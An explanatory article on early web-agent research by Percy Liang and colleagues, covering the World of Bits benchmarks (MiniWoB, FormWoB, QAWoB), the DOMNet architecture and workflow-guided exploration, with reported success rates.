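# Percy Liang's early web-agent research: World of Bits and workflow-guided exploration

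## What World of Bits was and how it turned websites into training tasks

Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford University. According to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang* page, he directs the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models and now works mainly on language models. In 2017 and 2018, before language models could operate a browser, Liang and colleagues published two papers on how to train programs to use websites as people do, by clicking, typing and scrolling. Researchers call these programs web agents.

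In *World of Bits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform that turns web pages into training tasks with scores. A year later, at the conference ICLR, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) presented *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, in which they used a handful of recordings of people doing a task to narrow down what an agent tries while it learns. OpenAI staff later reused the first project's name, giving the part of ChatGPT agent that operates a computer the codename "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

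Liang is the last author of both papers, the position usually given to the senior researcher in machine learning. Tianlin Shi is the only other person on both. Calling the work "Liang's research" is therefore shorthand, especially for the first paper. That project was developed partly at OpenAI, then a year-old nonprofit laboratory, and Andrej Karpathy, who worked there, still describes it as "my project at OpenAI". The credits for *Universe*, software that OpenAI released on 5 December 2016, list five people under "World of Bits": Karpathy, Shi, Linxi Fan, Jonathan Hernandez and Liang. The same five wrote the 2017 paper. The 2018 paper came entirely from Stanford, and its first three authors, Evan Zheran Liu, Kelvin Guu and Panupong Pasupat, contributed equally.

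### Booking a flight by trial and error

Both papers use flight booking as a test. An airline's search page might have a box for the departure city, a box for the destination, a calendar and a "Search" button. The browser stores this page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. The search form is a branch of the tree, and the boxes and the button are leaves on that branch.

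The agent receives a request, such as a trip from New York to Seattle on 3 March. It observes the page and picks an action, such as clicking the departure box. The page changes, and the agent observes it again and picks another action. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick actions. Liu and colleagues write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, which consists of the page and the request. An episode is one whole attempt, from the first page to success, failure or timeout.

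In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a poor policy and improves it by trial and error. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The goal is to maximize the expected value of the return, R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward after one action and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In a web task, almost every reward is zero. The agent gets no reward for clicking the departure box or typing "New York" into it. Only the final click on "Search" produces a score, which is good only if everything before it was right.

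This reward is sparse, meaning that very few sequences of actions earn it, which is a severe problem for an agent that begins by acting at random. Liu and colleagues later trained agents on an airline form where they put the chance of a random agent earning any positive reward below 10⁻²⁰. At a billion attempts per second, such an agent would take more than three thousand years, on average, to earn its first positive reward.

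People can help the agent by recording demonstrations, in which they fill in the form and press the button themselves. In behavioral cloning, researchers use these recordings to train the policy to predict what the person did next, given the page and the request, without any reward. At the time, researchers usually started with cloning and then continued with reinforcement learning, so that the agent's early attempts would at least resemble sensible ones. OpenAI had already noticed with its first browser tasks that reinforcement learning sometimes ran into "difficult exploration problems" where behavioral cloning succeeded.

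### Why web pages and not games or robots

Most reinforcement learning research in the mid-2010s used games, especially old Atari games, which run fast and have a built-in score. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that games had sped up progress in the field, but objected that they lack the "open-domain realism" of computer vision and language processing, which use photographs and text that people made for their own purposes. No designer decides everything the web contains, as one does for a game. An agent that could use ordinary web pages would also not need a special connection to each airline or shop, because it could use the pages made for human customers.

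Karpathy later described a similar motive. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he had doubted games would lead to general AI and had wanted "something like an accountant", an agent that does knowledge work in the digital world. He also called the project "way too early". His memory of the motive may be a little neater than the reality, but it fits what the team built.

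Robots also deal with the real world, but they are expensive and hard to duplicate, whereas a laboratory can run as many copies of a browser as its computers allow. Researchers can also inspect and change a web page's code. Demonstrations are easier to collect too, because almost anyone can fill in a web form, while teaching a robot arm by hand takes equipment and practice. OpenAI pointed out that people could record demonstrations in a browser without installing anything, which matters when the demonstrators are crowdworkers on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

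Agents that learn by trial and error make many mistakes, which is a problem on the web as it is with robots. Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, raised this problem about Universe as a whole in MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016). She said its environments were "a little cordoned off from society" and that the method would not carry over easily to places like schools and hospitals, where mistakes hurt people. An agent practicing on a live airline site would flood it with junk requests and might buy tickets, which is the reason OpenAI gave for training on recorded copies of such sites.

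### Universe, the software underneath

World of Bits ran on Universe, which OpenAI designed to turn any program that a person can operate into a training environment. The program runs inside a container, a sealed software package that behaves the same on any machine. For web tasks, the program is a Chrome browser. A remote-desktop server in the container sends the screen image to the agent and accepts its mouse movements and key presses. The agent receives its reward through a separate channel and needs no access to the program's internals.

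Universe keeps the browser running while the agent chooses an action, whereas most reinforcement learning software pauses the environment. The agent therefore cannot take "thinking breaks", as OpenAI put it in the library's documentation, and delay becomes part of the task. OpenAI measured an agent's reaction time at about 150 milliseconds over the public internet and 40 on a single machine.

Universe gave agents a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, but only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in its 2016 release came with a reward function. For games that displayed their score, OpenAI trained a separate network to read the digits off the screen. That method doesn't work on an airline's website, which shows no score when a customer picks the right date. Websites also change as fares move by the hour and companies redesign their pages, so two laboratories that train on the same site a month apart are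 training on different tasks.

Shi and colleagues said their main challenges were collecting many varied tasks and giving each a well-defined reward and a reproducible form, even though the web keeps changing. They made tasks in three ways, each with a different balance between realism and the researcher's control over the page.

### MiniWoB: pages written by hand

MiniWoB, short for Mini World of Bits, is a set of small web pages that the team wrote to provide the score that existing pages lack. Each page is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the size of an Atari screen, with an instruction at the top and an interface below it. A script on the page varies the details from one episode to the next and checks the outcome. One task, *book-flight*, is a simplified flight search. In others, the agent has to click a named button, find a file in a folder tree, deal with a message in a mock inbox or win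 at tic-tac-toe. OpenAI compared the set to MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that many researchers used to test image classifiers before moving to harder images.

The reward is zero until the episode ends, when it takes a value between −1 and 1. In the original scheme, any positive reward is multiplied by the fraction of time remaining, according to the *Reward* page of the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the collection. With a ten-second timer, an agent that succeeds after four seconds earns 0.6. This rewards speed but makes average scores ambiguous. An average of 0.5 could come from an agent that always succeeds and uses half its time, or from one that succeeds instantly in three episodes out of four and fails the fourth. Some tasks also give partial credit for partly correct answers, which makes the average even harder to interpret. For their own experiments, Liu and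 colleagues switched partial credit off and reported the success rate, the share of test episodes that succeed.

The number of MiniWoB tasks differs between sources. OpenAI announced 80 in December 2016, the 2017 paper describes 100, and the public set that Liu and colleagues used in 2018 again had 80. The difference comes from tasks that the team held back. OpenDILab's *Environments List*, a copy of older documentation, names 20 tasks that appear in the paper but were missing from OpenAI's website, and its remaining original tasks total exactly 80. According to Farama Foundation's *Environments List*, 18 of the 20 were meant as a hidden test set for agents that had not been tuned to those tasks. It is less clear why the other two, *button-delay* and *hover-shape*, were missing.

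The older documentation also sorts the 80 public tasks by what they demand of an agent:

| What the agent has to do | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Click elements and type words given in the instruction | 40 | Log in with a given name and password |
| Drag, scroll or select text | 16 | Sort numbers by dragging them into order |
| Type text that the instruction does not contain | 11 | Solve an equation for x |
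| Click an exact point inside a drawing | 8 | Bisect an angle |
| React at the right moment | 3 | Click moving items before they disappear |
| Move the pointer through a menu | 2 | Find an item in a nested menu |

Many of these pages, such as the one for bisecting an angle, are closer to puzzles than to ordinary websites, and even the more natural ones are tiny. Liu and colleagues counted roughly 10 to 50 DOM elements on a MiniWoB page, against more than 200 on a real airline's mobile page. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) credit MiniWoB and its 2018 extension, MiniWoB++, with pioneering small self-contained pages for low-level web interaction, but class both as testing interactions only outside of tasks. An agent might master a slider there without ever needing one to complete a larger task. That classification fits most of the set, but it fits less well for *book-flight*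 and the mock inbox, which require several steps toward a recognizable goal.

In return, the researcher controls the task. The page never changes unless someone edits it, the check for success is a few lines of code, and an agent can practice for millions of episodes without disturbing anyone. Researchers can also fix flaws in a page, which they couldn't do on a real airline's site. For example, the animations in *book-flight* caused trouble for some agents, so the collection now includes a version without them.

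### FormWoB: airline sites replayed from recordings

FormWoB extends the flight search task to real pages from the websites of four airlines, including Alaska Airlines and American Airlines. The agent receives its request as a list of fields and values, such as "Departure City: New York", and has to enter them into the airline's own form, which has its own calendar and autocomplete suggestions.

To keep these pages from changing, Shi and colleagues recorded them. When a browser loads a page or looks up an airport, it sends requests over HTTP, the web's basic protocol, and the airline's server sends back responses. The team stored these requests and responses using a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet. During training, the proxy answers each request from the agent's browser with the response recorded for that same request, without contacting the airline's server.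 The page's own scripts still run in the browser, so menus and calendars work as they did on the day of the recording.

Recording the traffic also makes a reward possible. When the agent presses "Search", the browser puts the form's contents into a request as named fields and values. The environment compares these with the values the agent was told to enter, and the reward is the fraction that match. In the original Alaska Airlines task, the goal was always a round trip, with two airports and two dates. An agent that enters only the return date incorrectly gets a reward of 0.75. Although the task is described as booking a flight, it ends when the agent submits the search, before any ticket is bought.

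Partial credit of this kind is more lenient than all-or-nothing scoring, but the agent still goes through a long series of clicks without reward, because it receives credit only when it submits the form. Liu and colleagues, who followed the same scheme in 2018, gave partial credit only if every required field had something in it.

FormWoB can replay only the responses saved during recording. If the agent searches for an airport that nobody looked up, or follows a link that nobody followed, FormWoB has no response to return and ends the episode with a reward of zero, the lowest score on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent gets this score even if the action was sensible. A customer on the live site who strays to the baggage rules can press "back" and carry on, but in FormWoB an unrecorded detour ends the episode, so an agent has little chance to learn how to recover from one.

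The pages are real, but the recorded server behind them reproduces less of the site's behavior the further an agent strays from what the recorders did. This affects reinforcement learning more than behavioral cloning, because an agent learning by trial and error strays constantly. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the Alaska Airlines page in 2018, they replaced the recorded server with a small script and fixed the page's date at 1 March 2017.

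### QAWoB: questions from crowdworkers

Researchers had to set up each of the four airline form tasks individually. To get the variety of the web, Shi and colleagues needed a way to make tasks without programming for each new site, so they treated web tasks as question answering. They asked crowdworkers, people paid online for small jobs, to write questions that someone could answer by using a given website.

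Crowdworkers wrote query templates with blanks, such as "What is the cheapest flight from ___ to ___ on ___?" for a travel site. Each way of filling the blanks gives a separate query. The resulting dataset, QAWoB, has 521 templates and 13,550 queries. For 11,650 of the queries (86%), workers also marked where the answer appears on the page. The reward depends only on whether the agent clicks the marked answer. Workers could also demonstrate how to find an answer with keyboard and mouse. As with the airline sites, cached traffic was used to build an offline approximation of each site.

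This is a clever way around the reward problem. A programmer who wants to score a flight search has to understand what the airline's form sends to the server, while a crowdworker who marks an answer only has to understand the question. Checking whether the agent clicked in the right place works for both a recipe site and a bus timetable, so the number of tasks can grow with the budget for crowdwork. Unlike the MiniWoB puzzles, the tasks also start from what people thought was worth asking of a website.

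The researcher has less control over the quality of these tasks, which depends on the care of the different people who wrote the questions, filled in the blanks and marked the answers. A correct answer that appears twice on a page, for example, may be marked in only one place. The agent gets no credit for coming close, so the reward is sparser than FormWoB's. The recordings are as brittle as before, and they now cover hundreds of templates instead of four forms. Question answering also leaves out much of what people do online. Clicking on a price is a fair test of whether an agent can find it, but clicking on an answer can't show that the agent has sent an email or changed a reservation.

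Later researchers have described the trade-off in similar terms. Pham-Dinh and colleagues write that web benchmarks aim for realism, reproducibility or coverage. *ASPERA* (2025), a paper on testing how well agents plan complex actions, grades older benchmarks on four criteria in a table. It credits FormWoB and QAWoB, which share a row, with a realistic environment and diverse human tasks, but not with dynamic interaction or checks of functional correctness. MiniWoB++ gets the opposite grade on all four. The pattern is right, but the two negative grades are too harsh on FormWoB, because its agents operate working forms and its reward checks what they submitted. It does lack a server that can answer a request nobody made before.

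When Liang's group returned to web agents in 2018, they kept 40 of the MiniWoB tasks, wrote new ones in the same style, and used a single airline site. They did not train any agents on QAWoB.

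## How the agents read pages and chose actions

Shi and colleagues wanted an agent that uses a web page the way a person does, so their 2017 agent takes the screen image as input and outputs mouse and keyboard actions. But a network trained from scratch on ten minutes of clicking per task is unlikely to learn to recognize letters from the image alone, let alone match "Seattle" in the request to the same word on the page. The software therefore compares the request with the page's text, taken from the DOM, and marks where on the screen the two overlap. The network receives the image along with this map, on which a button containing a word from the request stands out.

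A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, turns the two inputs into an action. It passes small filters over the picture, each responding to a simple pattern such as an edge, and combines the results layer by layer. The team built two versions. GlobalCNN reduces the whole screen to one list of numbers and picks an action from that. LocalCNN keeps the layout of the screen, so the score for clicking a spot comes mainly from the patch of screen around it. LocalCNN seems better suited to clicking, since a "Submit" button is the same wherever it appears on the page.

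### Mouse positions and typed characters

A MiniWoB page is small but still has tens of thousands of pixels, and most neighboring pixels belong to the same button. So the team laid a grid of 20 by 20 positions over the page and allowed three mouse actions at each position, including a click. This gave the agent 1,200 possible mouse actions at every step, far more than the handful of joystick moves in an Atari game.

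Typing is even harder to learn by random search. An agent that picks letters freely has 26⁷, or about eight billion, ways to type seven of them, and only one spells "Seattle". The 2017 agent instead uses a pointer into the request. It chooses which field of the request to copy from, and the software types the next character of that field and moves the pointer forward by one. To enter "Seattle", the agent chooses the destination field seven times in a row. If the request has four fields, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of seven choices, which is still a lot for random search but no longer hopeless. The agent can still stop early or switch fields in the middle of a word. The pointer also doesn't help with tasks such as solving an equation, where the right text isn't in the request.

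### Copying people, then practicing

People first recorded ten minutes of demonstrations for each of the 100 MiniWoB tasks, about 17 hours in total. The recordings gave about 720,000 pairs of a state and the action a person took in it, or twelve pairs per second. At that rate, many pairs presumably show someone still moving the cursor toward a button or reading the instruction, so the dataset is less informative than its size suggests.

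Behavioral cloning adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximizing the sum of log π(a|s) over all the pairs. Training then continued with A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which several copies of the agent practice in parallel and update a shared network. Besides the policy (the "actor"), A3C trains a "critic", V(s), which estimates the return the agent can expect from state s. After an action, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction

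(R − V(s)) ∇θ log π(a|s),

where R is the return that followed. If the outcome beat the critic's estimate, the action becomes more likely, and if it fell short, less likely.

When rewards are sparse, every attempt at a task may fail. The critic then learns to predict failure, R − V(s) shrinks toward zero, and the agent has almost nothing to learn from. The cloned policy was meant to prevent this by succeeding at least occasionally.

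### The 2017 scores

Shi and colleagues reported success rates on MiniWoB as a percentage of the human rate, so an agent that completes a task 45% of the time scores 50% if people complete it 90% of the time. An agent acting at random scored 20.8%. Cloning 17 hours of human demonstrations raised the score to 24.8%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 34.8%.

The random score is high for an agent with 1,200 choices per step because many MiniWoB tasks need only one click on a fairly large target. Suppose a button covers ten of the 400 grid positions and a wrong click carries no penalty. Each random action then has a 10 in 1,200 chance of clicking the button. An agent that acts twelve times a second gets 120 tries in ten seconds, which gives it about a 63% chance of clicking the button at least once. Because a random agent can do well on such tasks without understanding anything,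 a trained agent's score on them is weak evidence of whether it read the instruction.

The trained agent averaged 34.8%, with 48.5% on clicking tasks but only 7.8% on keyboard tasks and 4.3% on compound tasks, which combine several kinds of action. To log in, an agent has to click the name box, type every character of the name, do the same for the password and press the button. Random actions almost never complete this sequence, so reinforcement learning had few successes to reinforce.

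The team counted a task as "solved" when the agent reached half the human success rate, so an agent that failed half the time could pass. This was a reasonable bar for a new benchmark, but a low one for practical use.

On FormWoB's Alaska Airlines page, the best 2017 agent earned an average reward of 0.57 after about 80 demonstrations, according to Liu and colleagues. Each of the four fields was worth a quarter of the reward, so the agent got a little over two fields right per search on average. That is better than one would expect from the keyboard scores on MiniWoB, but partial credit overstates how useful the result is, since a search with the right airports and the wrong dates doesn't help a traveler much.

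On the real sites, Shi and colleagues most often saw the agent fail by leaving the states that the demonstrators had visited. A person filling in a form rarely opens the wrong menu, so the recordings contain few examples of closing one. Once the agent makes a mistake, it faces a page unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. Even without this effect, an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time gets eleven steps right in a row only 31% of the time. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach recovery, but with FormWoB's recordings, the episode often ended at the first detour.

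More demonstrations would help, but perhaps less than expected. For *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind collected about 6,300 hours of demonstrations, almost 400 times the 2017 amount. Their agent still scored 0.00 on both the login task and *book-flight* when they trained it by cloning alone. With reinforcement learning added, it scored 1.00 on the login task and 0.87 on *book-flight*.

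### DOMNet: reading the tree

For the 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with DOMNet, a network that works on the DOM directly. It takes the request and a list of the elements on the page, and outputs an action on one of those elements. The action is either to click the element or to type a string from the request into it. Typing "Seattle" into a box takes one step, including selecting the box, whereas the 2017 agent needed a click and seven keystrokes.

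DOMNet turns each element into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The embedding has four parts:

- The base embedding covers the element's own attributes, such as its tag (button, text box, image), its style classes and its text.
- The spatial-neighbor embedding is the sum of the base embeddings of all elements within 30 pixels.
- The tree-neighbor embedding covers relatives in the DOM tree. DOMNet groups the other elements by the depth of the lowest ancestor they share with this one, using depths 3 to 6. For each group, it passes the base embeddings through a learned linear layer and keeps the largest value in each position.
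- The goal-match embedding is the sum of the embeddings of all words in the element that also appear in the request.

Tree neighbors are based on the idea that two elements are more closely related when their shared ancestor is deeper in the page's tree. Elements in the same row of a form probably belong together, while elements whose only shared ancestor is the page itself have little to do with each other.

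The goal-match embedding serves the same purpose as the 2017 text map, but it attaches the match to an element instead of a region of the screen. It only detects exact word matches. If the request contains "large" and the page contains "big", the goal-match embedding is empty, and the network has to learn the connection from the embeddings of the two words.

### A checkbox and its label

The neighbor embeddings matter most for elements that carry no text. For example, a page might have six checkboxes, each labeled with a different word, and an instruction to tick the one marked "apple". A person sees each word beside its box, but the DOM stores the box and the word as separate items. According to Farama Foundation's *Observation Space* page, the benchmark now lists a piece of text as its own element with the tag "t", and the checkbox as an input element with an empty text field.

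All six checkboxes therefore have the same tag, the same classes and no words, so their base embeddings are identical and their goal-match embeddings are empty. A network given only these embeddings would have to give all six boxes the same probability. When each box's embedding includes the base embedding of its label, the boxes differ, and the network can learn to give the box next to "apple" a higher probability. On a page this small, a radius of 30 pixels may also include the labels above and below, and then the tree neighbors can help show which label belongs to which box.

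Jia, Kiros and Ba (2019), in *DOM-Q-NET*, tested this on their own network, which uses learned weights to pass information between connected elements of the tree. They removed the part that carries neighbor information and retrained the network on the checkbox task. It failed because many elements then had identical representations. They describe DOMNet's fixed radius and tree depths as a hand-crafted version of the same message passing, which seems fair. The experiment supports giving the network information about neighbors, but not DOMNet's specific method of doing so.

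### From embeddings to an action

DOMNet chooses its action through a series of attention steps. In each step, the network compares a query, a list of numbers describing the kind of item to find, with each item in a collection. It gives every item a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and can use these weights to take a weighted average of the items.

DOMNet first attends over the elements to summarize the page. It then uses that summary as a query over the request to find the parts that matter now, which on a half-filled flight form could be the destination. Some actions, such as closing a pop-up, don't depend on the request, so the network can ignore it by attending to a blank item instead. The summaries of the page and request together form a new query over the elements, and the resulting attention weights are the probabilities of acting on each element.

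DOMNet decides whether to click the selected element or type into it, and attends over the request again to pick the string to type. It picks a field if the request is a list of fields, or the first and last words of a phrase to copy if the request is an English sentence. The network also outputs the critic's value estimate, V(s).

DOMNet assigns weights to whatever elements are present, so it works on pages of any size without a grid. It also can't miss a button by a few pixels. However, it can act only on elements, so it can't drag a slider or click an exact point inside a drawing. The 2017 agent could attempt both and sometimes did well, scoring 98% on finding the center of a circle and 80% on bisecting an angle.

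### The two networks compared

Liu and colleagues trained DOMNet in two ways. One was workflow-guided exploration, their new method for using demonstrations. The other was cloning followed by reinforcement learning, as in 2017, and this version allows a comparison of the networks. They took the 40 public MiniWoB tasks that need only DOMNet's two kinds of action. Averaging their published scores over these tasks gives about 33% for the 2017 agent and 68% for DOMNet. DOMNet did better on 29 tasks, the same on four and worse on seven. Some of the success rates:

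| Task | 2017 agent | DOMNet, cloning plus RL |
|---|---|---|
| Click a named button | 62% | 100% |
| Tick the named checkboxes | 48% | 98% |
| Type a given text | 0% | 100% |
| Log in with a name and password | 0% | 99% |
| Deal with a message in an inbox | 3% | 43% |
| Find a result in a search engine | 0% | 26% |
| Click a named tab | 97% | 55% |
| Enter a date | 61% | 0% |
| Book a flight | 0% | 0% |

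The largest gains are on short typing tasks, where the 2017 agent had scored nothing. On *book-flight*, neither agent ever succeeded.

DOMNet differed from the 2017 agent in both architecture and action space, so comparing the two agents can't show how much each change contributed. Liu and colleagues say the comparison "roughly" shows the architecture's contribution, since both agents had the same training procedure, but this gives the architecture too much credit. Logging in takes DOMNet three actions: type the name, type the password, and click the button. The 2017 agent had to click each box and type its text one character at a time. A jump from 0% to 99% may owe more to the simpler actions than to better reading of the page. Farama Foundation's *Action Space* page still lists clicks at coordinates and clicks on named elements as separate options, so researchers can test one network with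 both.

DOMNet's lead is more impressive because it learned from ten demonstrations per task, while the 2017 agent learned from about 200. Liu and colleagues also changed the rewards by switching off partial credit. An agent that learns to collect partial credit may score worse on full successes. The choice of tasks favored DOMNet as well, since it left out the half of the public set that DOMNet could not handle.

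Jia and colleagues later used element-level actions like DOMNet's, without demonstrations, and reached 100% on most of the tasks they took from the 2018 comparison. A lack of demonstrations is therefore unlikely to explain why the 2017 agent failed on the simpler tasks, although Jia and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm. Humphreys and colleagues gave their agent both the screen image and the DOM, then removed each in turn. Performance fell by 75% without the DOM and much less without the image, even on tasks with drawings, because MiniWoB's DOM lists the shapes in them. This is good evidence that access to the DOM explains much of DOMNet's lead, at least on these pages.

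The same team found no need for element-level actions. Their agent did better with a mouse and keyboard than with clicks on named elements, but the test favored the mouse because the demonstrations were mouse recordings and some tasks require dragging. They also had 2.4 million demonstrations. When they cut these to about six hours' worth, the agent quickly overfit, memorizing the recordings instead of learning the task, and did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Liu and colleagues had far less data than even the reduced set, with ten demonstrations per task.

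## Workflow-guided exploration: using demonstrations to narrow the search

DOMNet still failed many of the longer tasks after behavioral cloning on ten demonstrations per task, followed by reinforcement learning. Both training steps have a weakness.

Ten recordings cover very little of what an agent can meet on a website. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019), a later paper on web agents, reports more than 14 million possible instructions in one flight-booking environment. A flexible network can copy ten recordings perfectly by memorizing details they happen to share, and then fail on the next page. A smaller network would memorize less, but Liu and colleagues argue that it would also lose the flexibility it needs to reason about page layouts. Reinforcement learning doesn't need recordings, but its reward is too sparse when the form is long.

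In workflow-guided exploration (WGE), a policy much simpler than DOMNet uses the demonstrations to limit what it tries while it searches for successful episodes. DOMNet learns from those episodes and never trains on the demonstrations.

### From a demonstration to a lattice of workflows

Suppose someone demonstrates how to forward Bob's message to Alice. They click the message, click "Forward", type "Alice" into the recipient box and click "Send". A workflow describes these steps more loosely, without specifying which email or which box: click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, and click a "Send" button.

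Formally, each step of a workflow is a constraint *z*, a function that takes the page state *s* and returns a set *z(s)* of allowed actions. Liu and colleagues designed a small language for writing constraints. Each one allows either clicking or typing, and picks out elements by some combination of:

- their HTML tag, such as `img` for an image
- their text, matched fully or partly
- their position, either within 30 pixels of another element or in the same row or column
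- their style class, as an extra filter.

The text in a constraint can be a fixed word, such as "Bob", or a reference to the request, such as "whatever name is in the *from* field". Descriptions can nest, as in "an element in the same row as the word 'to'". The team capped the nesting at three levels and reserved the third for the style filter, because otherwise the number of useless constraints would grow too quickly.

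For each recorded action ã_t on page s̃_t, the algorithm lists every constraint that would have allowed that action:

Z_t = {z : ã_t ∈ z(s̃_t)}.

For the click on Bob's message, the list includes "near the text 'Bob'", "near the name in the *from* field" and "any `div`", a generic container found throughout most pages. All three fit the recording. If the message in the next episode comes from Carol, the first constraint points to the wrong place and the third allows clicks almost anywhere, so only the second is still useful. A single demonstration can't show which constraint will carry over, so the algorithm keeps them all and uses the reward to choose among them.

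Any choice of one constraint per step is a workflow, so the full set is Z₁ × … × Z_T. Fifty constraints at each of four steps would give 50⁴, or 6.25 million, workflows. The algorithm can represent all of them with only 200 edges in a lattice, a graph in which every path from start to finish is one workflow. It also adds shortcuts that skip a step, in case the demonstrator clicked the background by accident, or merge two steps, such as typing twice into the same box.

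### How the workflow policy explores

At the start of an episode with request *g*, the workflow policy π_w picks a demonstration *d* with probability

p(d|g) ∝ exp(sim(g, g_d)),

where g_d is the request in the demonstration. The similarity is 1 if the two requests have the same field names and −∞ if they don't. Since exp(−∞) is zero, this is simply a uniform choice among the demonstrations with matching fields. The mock inbox shows why the choice matters. On the project's web page, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) explain that its requests can be to forward, reply to or delete an email. A request to forward one names a recipient, so it won't match a demonstration of deleting one.

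At each step *t*, the policy samples a constraint from the chosen demonstration's lattice with probability

π_w(z|d,t) ∝ exp(ψ_{z,t,d}),

where ψ is a single learned number for each constraint at each step of each demonstration. It then picks uniformly among the actions that the constraint allows, so each has probability 1/|z(s_t)|.

After the episode, the policy updates ψ with a variant of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, in the direction

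Σ_t (G_t − v_{d,t}) ∇_ψ log Σ_z p(a_t|z,s_t) π_w(z|d,t).

Here G_t is the return from step *t* onward, and v_{d,t} is a baseline that serves as the critic. The inner sum runs over all constraints, so each one that allowed the action gets a share of the credit, even if the policy did not sample it. For a single constraint, the gradient is P(z|a_t) − π_w(z|d,t). The first term is the probability that this constraint produced the observed action, and the second is the constraint's prior probability.

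### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A page has 20 clickable elements, one of which is right. The lattice offers three constraints, which start out equally likely:

| Constraint | Clicks it allows | Chance of the right click | Probability at first | Probability after one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1, the right one | 1 | 33% | 54% |
| Broad | 10, including the right one | 0.1 | 33% | 24% |
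| Misleading | 5, all wrong | 0 | 33% | 22% |

The workflow policy makes the right click with probability (1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.37, against 0.05 for a random click. On a task with four such steps, the policy succeeds about once in 55 attempts, and random clicking once in 160,000.

The last column shows the effect of one successful episode, assuming a learning rate of 1 and a return that beats the baseline by 1. Given the right click, the probability that the narrow constraint produced it is 1/1.1 = 0.91, so its ψ rises by 0.91 − 0.33 = 0.58. The broad constraint's ψ falls by 0.24 even though it allowed the right click, because the narrow one is much more likely to have produced it. The chance of the right click is now 0.57, and the policy completes all four steps about once in ten attempts.

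This depends heavily on having a narrow constraint that fits. If the language could express only the broad constraint, the policy would succeed once in 10,000 attempts.

### Why the workflow policy ignores the page

The numbers ψ depend on the demonstration and the time step but not on the page state, so the page has no effect on which constraint the policy chooses. Liu and colleagues call this "environment-blindness". The page still affects which actions a constraint allows, since "near the sender's name" picks out a different element in every inbox.

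The policy therefore has far fewer parameters to learn than a neural network (200 values of ψ for the lattice with 200 edges), so it can improve after a few successes. It also can't memorize irrelevant details of a page, because it never uses them to choose a constraint.

The drawback is visible in the workflows that the policy learned. One workflow for a search engine task types the name, clicks "Search", clicks ">" to turn the page and then clicks the result with that name. This works for a request for the fifth result, but a request for the first result has the same fields, and the workflow would turn the page and miss it. On the Alaska Airlines site, a workflow learned from a request for three first-class passengers clicks "+" twice and then clicks "First", and it would do the same for one passenger in economy.

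Other researchers had also tried to keep exploration close to demonstrations, but Liu and colleagues defined closeness by actions instead of states. It's hard to say in general when two pages are alike, such as two people's inboxes with different emails, but it's easy to define when two actions both type a username into a text box. Earlier systems that restricted an agent's actions in a similar way required programmers to write the restrictions for each task. WGE derives them from demonstrations, which people can record without knowing how to program.

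### Training DOMNet on the successes

Whenever an episode earns the full reward of +1, the algorithm stores it in a replay buffer, a pool of past episodes. Once the buffer is large enough, DOMNet starts training on samples from it with A2C, a version of the 2017 agent's A3C in which the parallel copies update the network at the same time. Because the buffer contains only successes, this part of the training is close to behavioral cloning, except that the recordings come from the search. Each new episode has new names, dates and page contents, and the supply of recordings grows as training continues. This is probably the main reason DOMNet overfits less than it does with ten human recordings.

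DOMNet also attempts the task, learns from its successes and failures, and adds the successes to the buffer, so it can improve on what the workflow policy finds. In the final test, DOMNet acts without any workflow.

### Results on MiniWoB and MiniWoB++

On the 40 MiniWoB tasks, DOMNet's average success rate was about 84% with WGE, compared with 68% with cloning and reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 0% to 96% on entering a date and from 26% to 99% on the search engine task. But WGE scored 0% on both *book-flight* and *guess-number*, and the 2017 agent had reached 20% on *guess-number*.

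Behavioral cloning already had a success rate close to 100% on many of the simpler tasks, so the team wrote harder ones and released them as MiniWoB++. The new tasks have more steps, synonyms in place of exact words, forms that change from one episode to the next, or requests in ordinary English. The name now covers the whole collection that the Farama Foundation maintains, which has grown to over 100 environments.

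The table gives success rates for eight of these new tasks (marked with a plus sign) and three related MiniWoB tasks. "Steps" is the number of actions a perfect agent needs for the longest request.

| Task | Steps | Cloning plus RL | Workflow policy alone | WGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *click-checkboxes*: tick up to 6 named boxes | 7 | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| *click-checkboxes-large*+: tick 5 to 12 boxes | 13 | 0% | 43% | 84% |
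| *click-checkboxes-soft*+: request uses synonyms | 7 | 51% | 34% | 94% |
| *click-checkboxes-transfer*+: train on 0 to 3 boxes only | 7 | 64% | 17% | 64% |
| *multi-ordering*+: form fields change order | 4 | 5% | 78% | 100% |
| *multi-layout*+: form changes layout | 4 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| *social-media*: act on one tweet | 2 | 15% | 2% | 100% |
| *social-media-all*+: act on all matching tweets | 12 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
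| *social-media-some*+: act on a given number of them | 12 | 2% | 3% | 42% |
| *email-inbox*: handle a message | 4 | 43% | 3% | 99% |
| *email-inbox-nl*+: the same, with requests in English | 4 | 28% | 0% | 93% |

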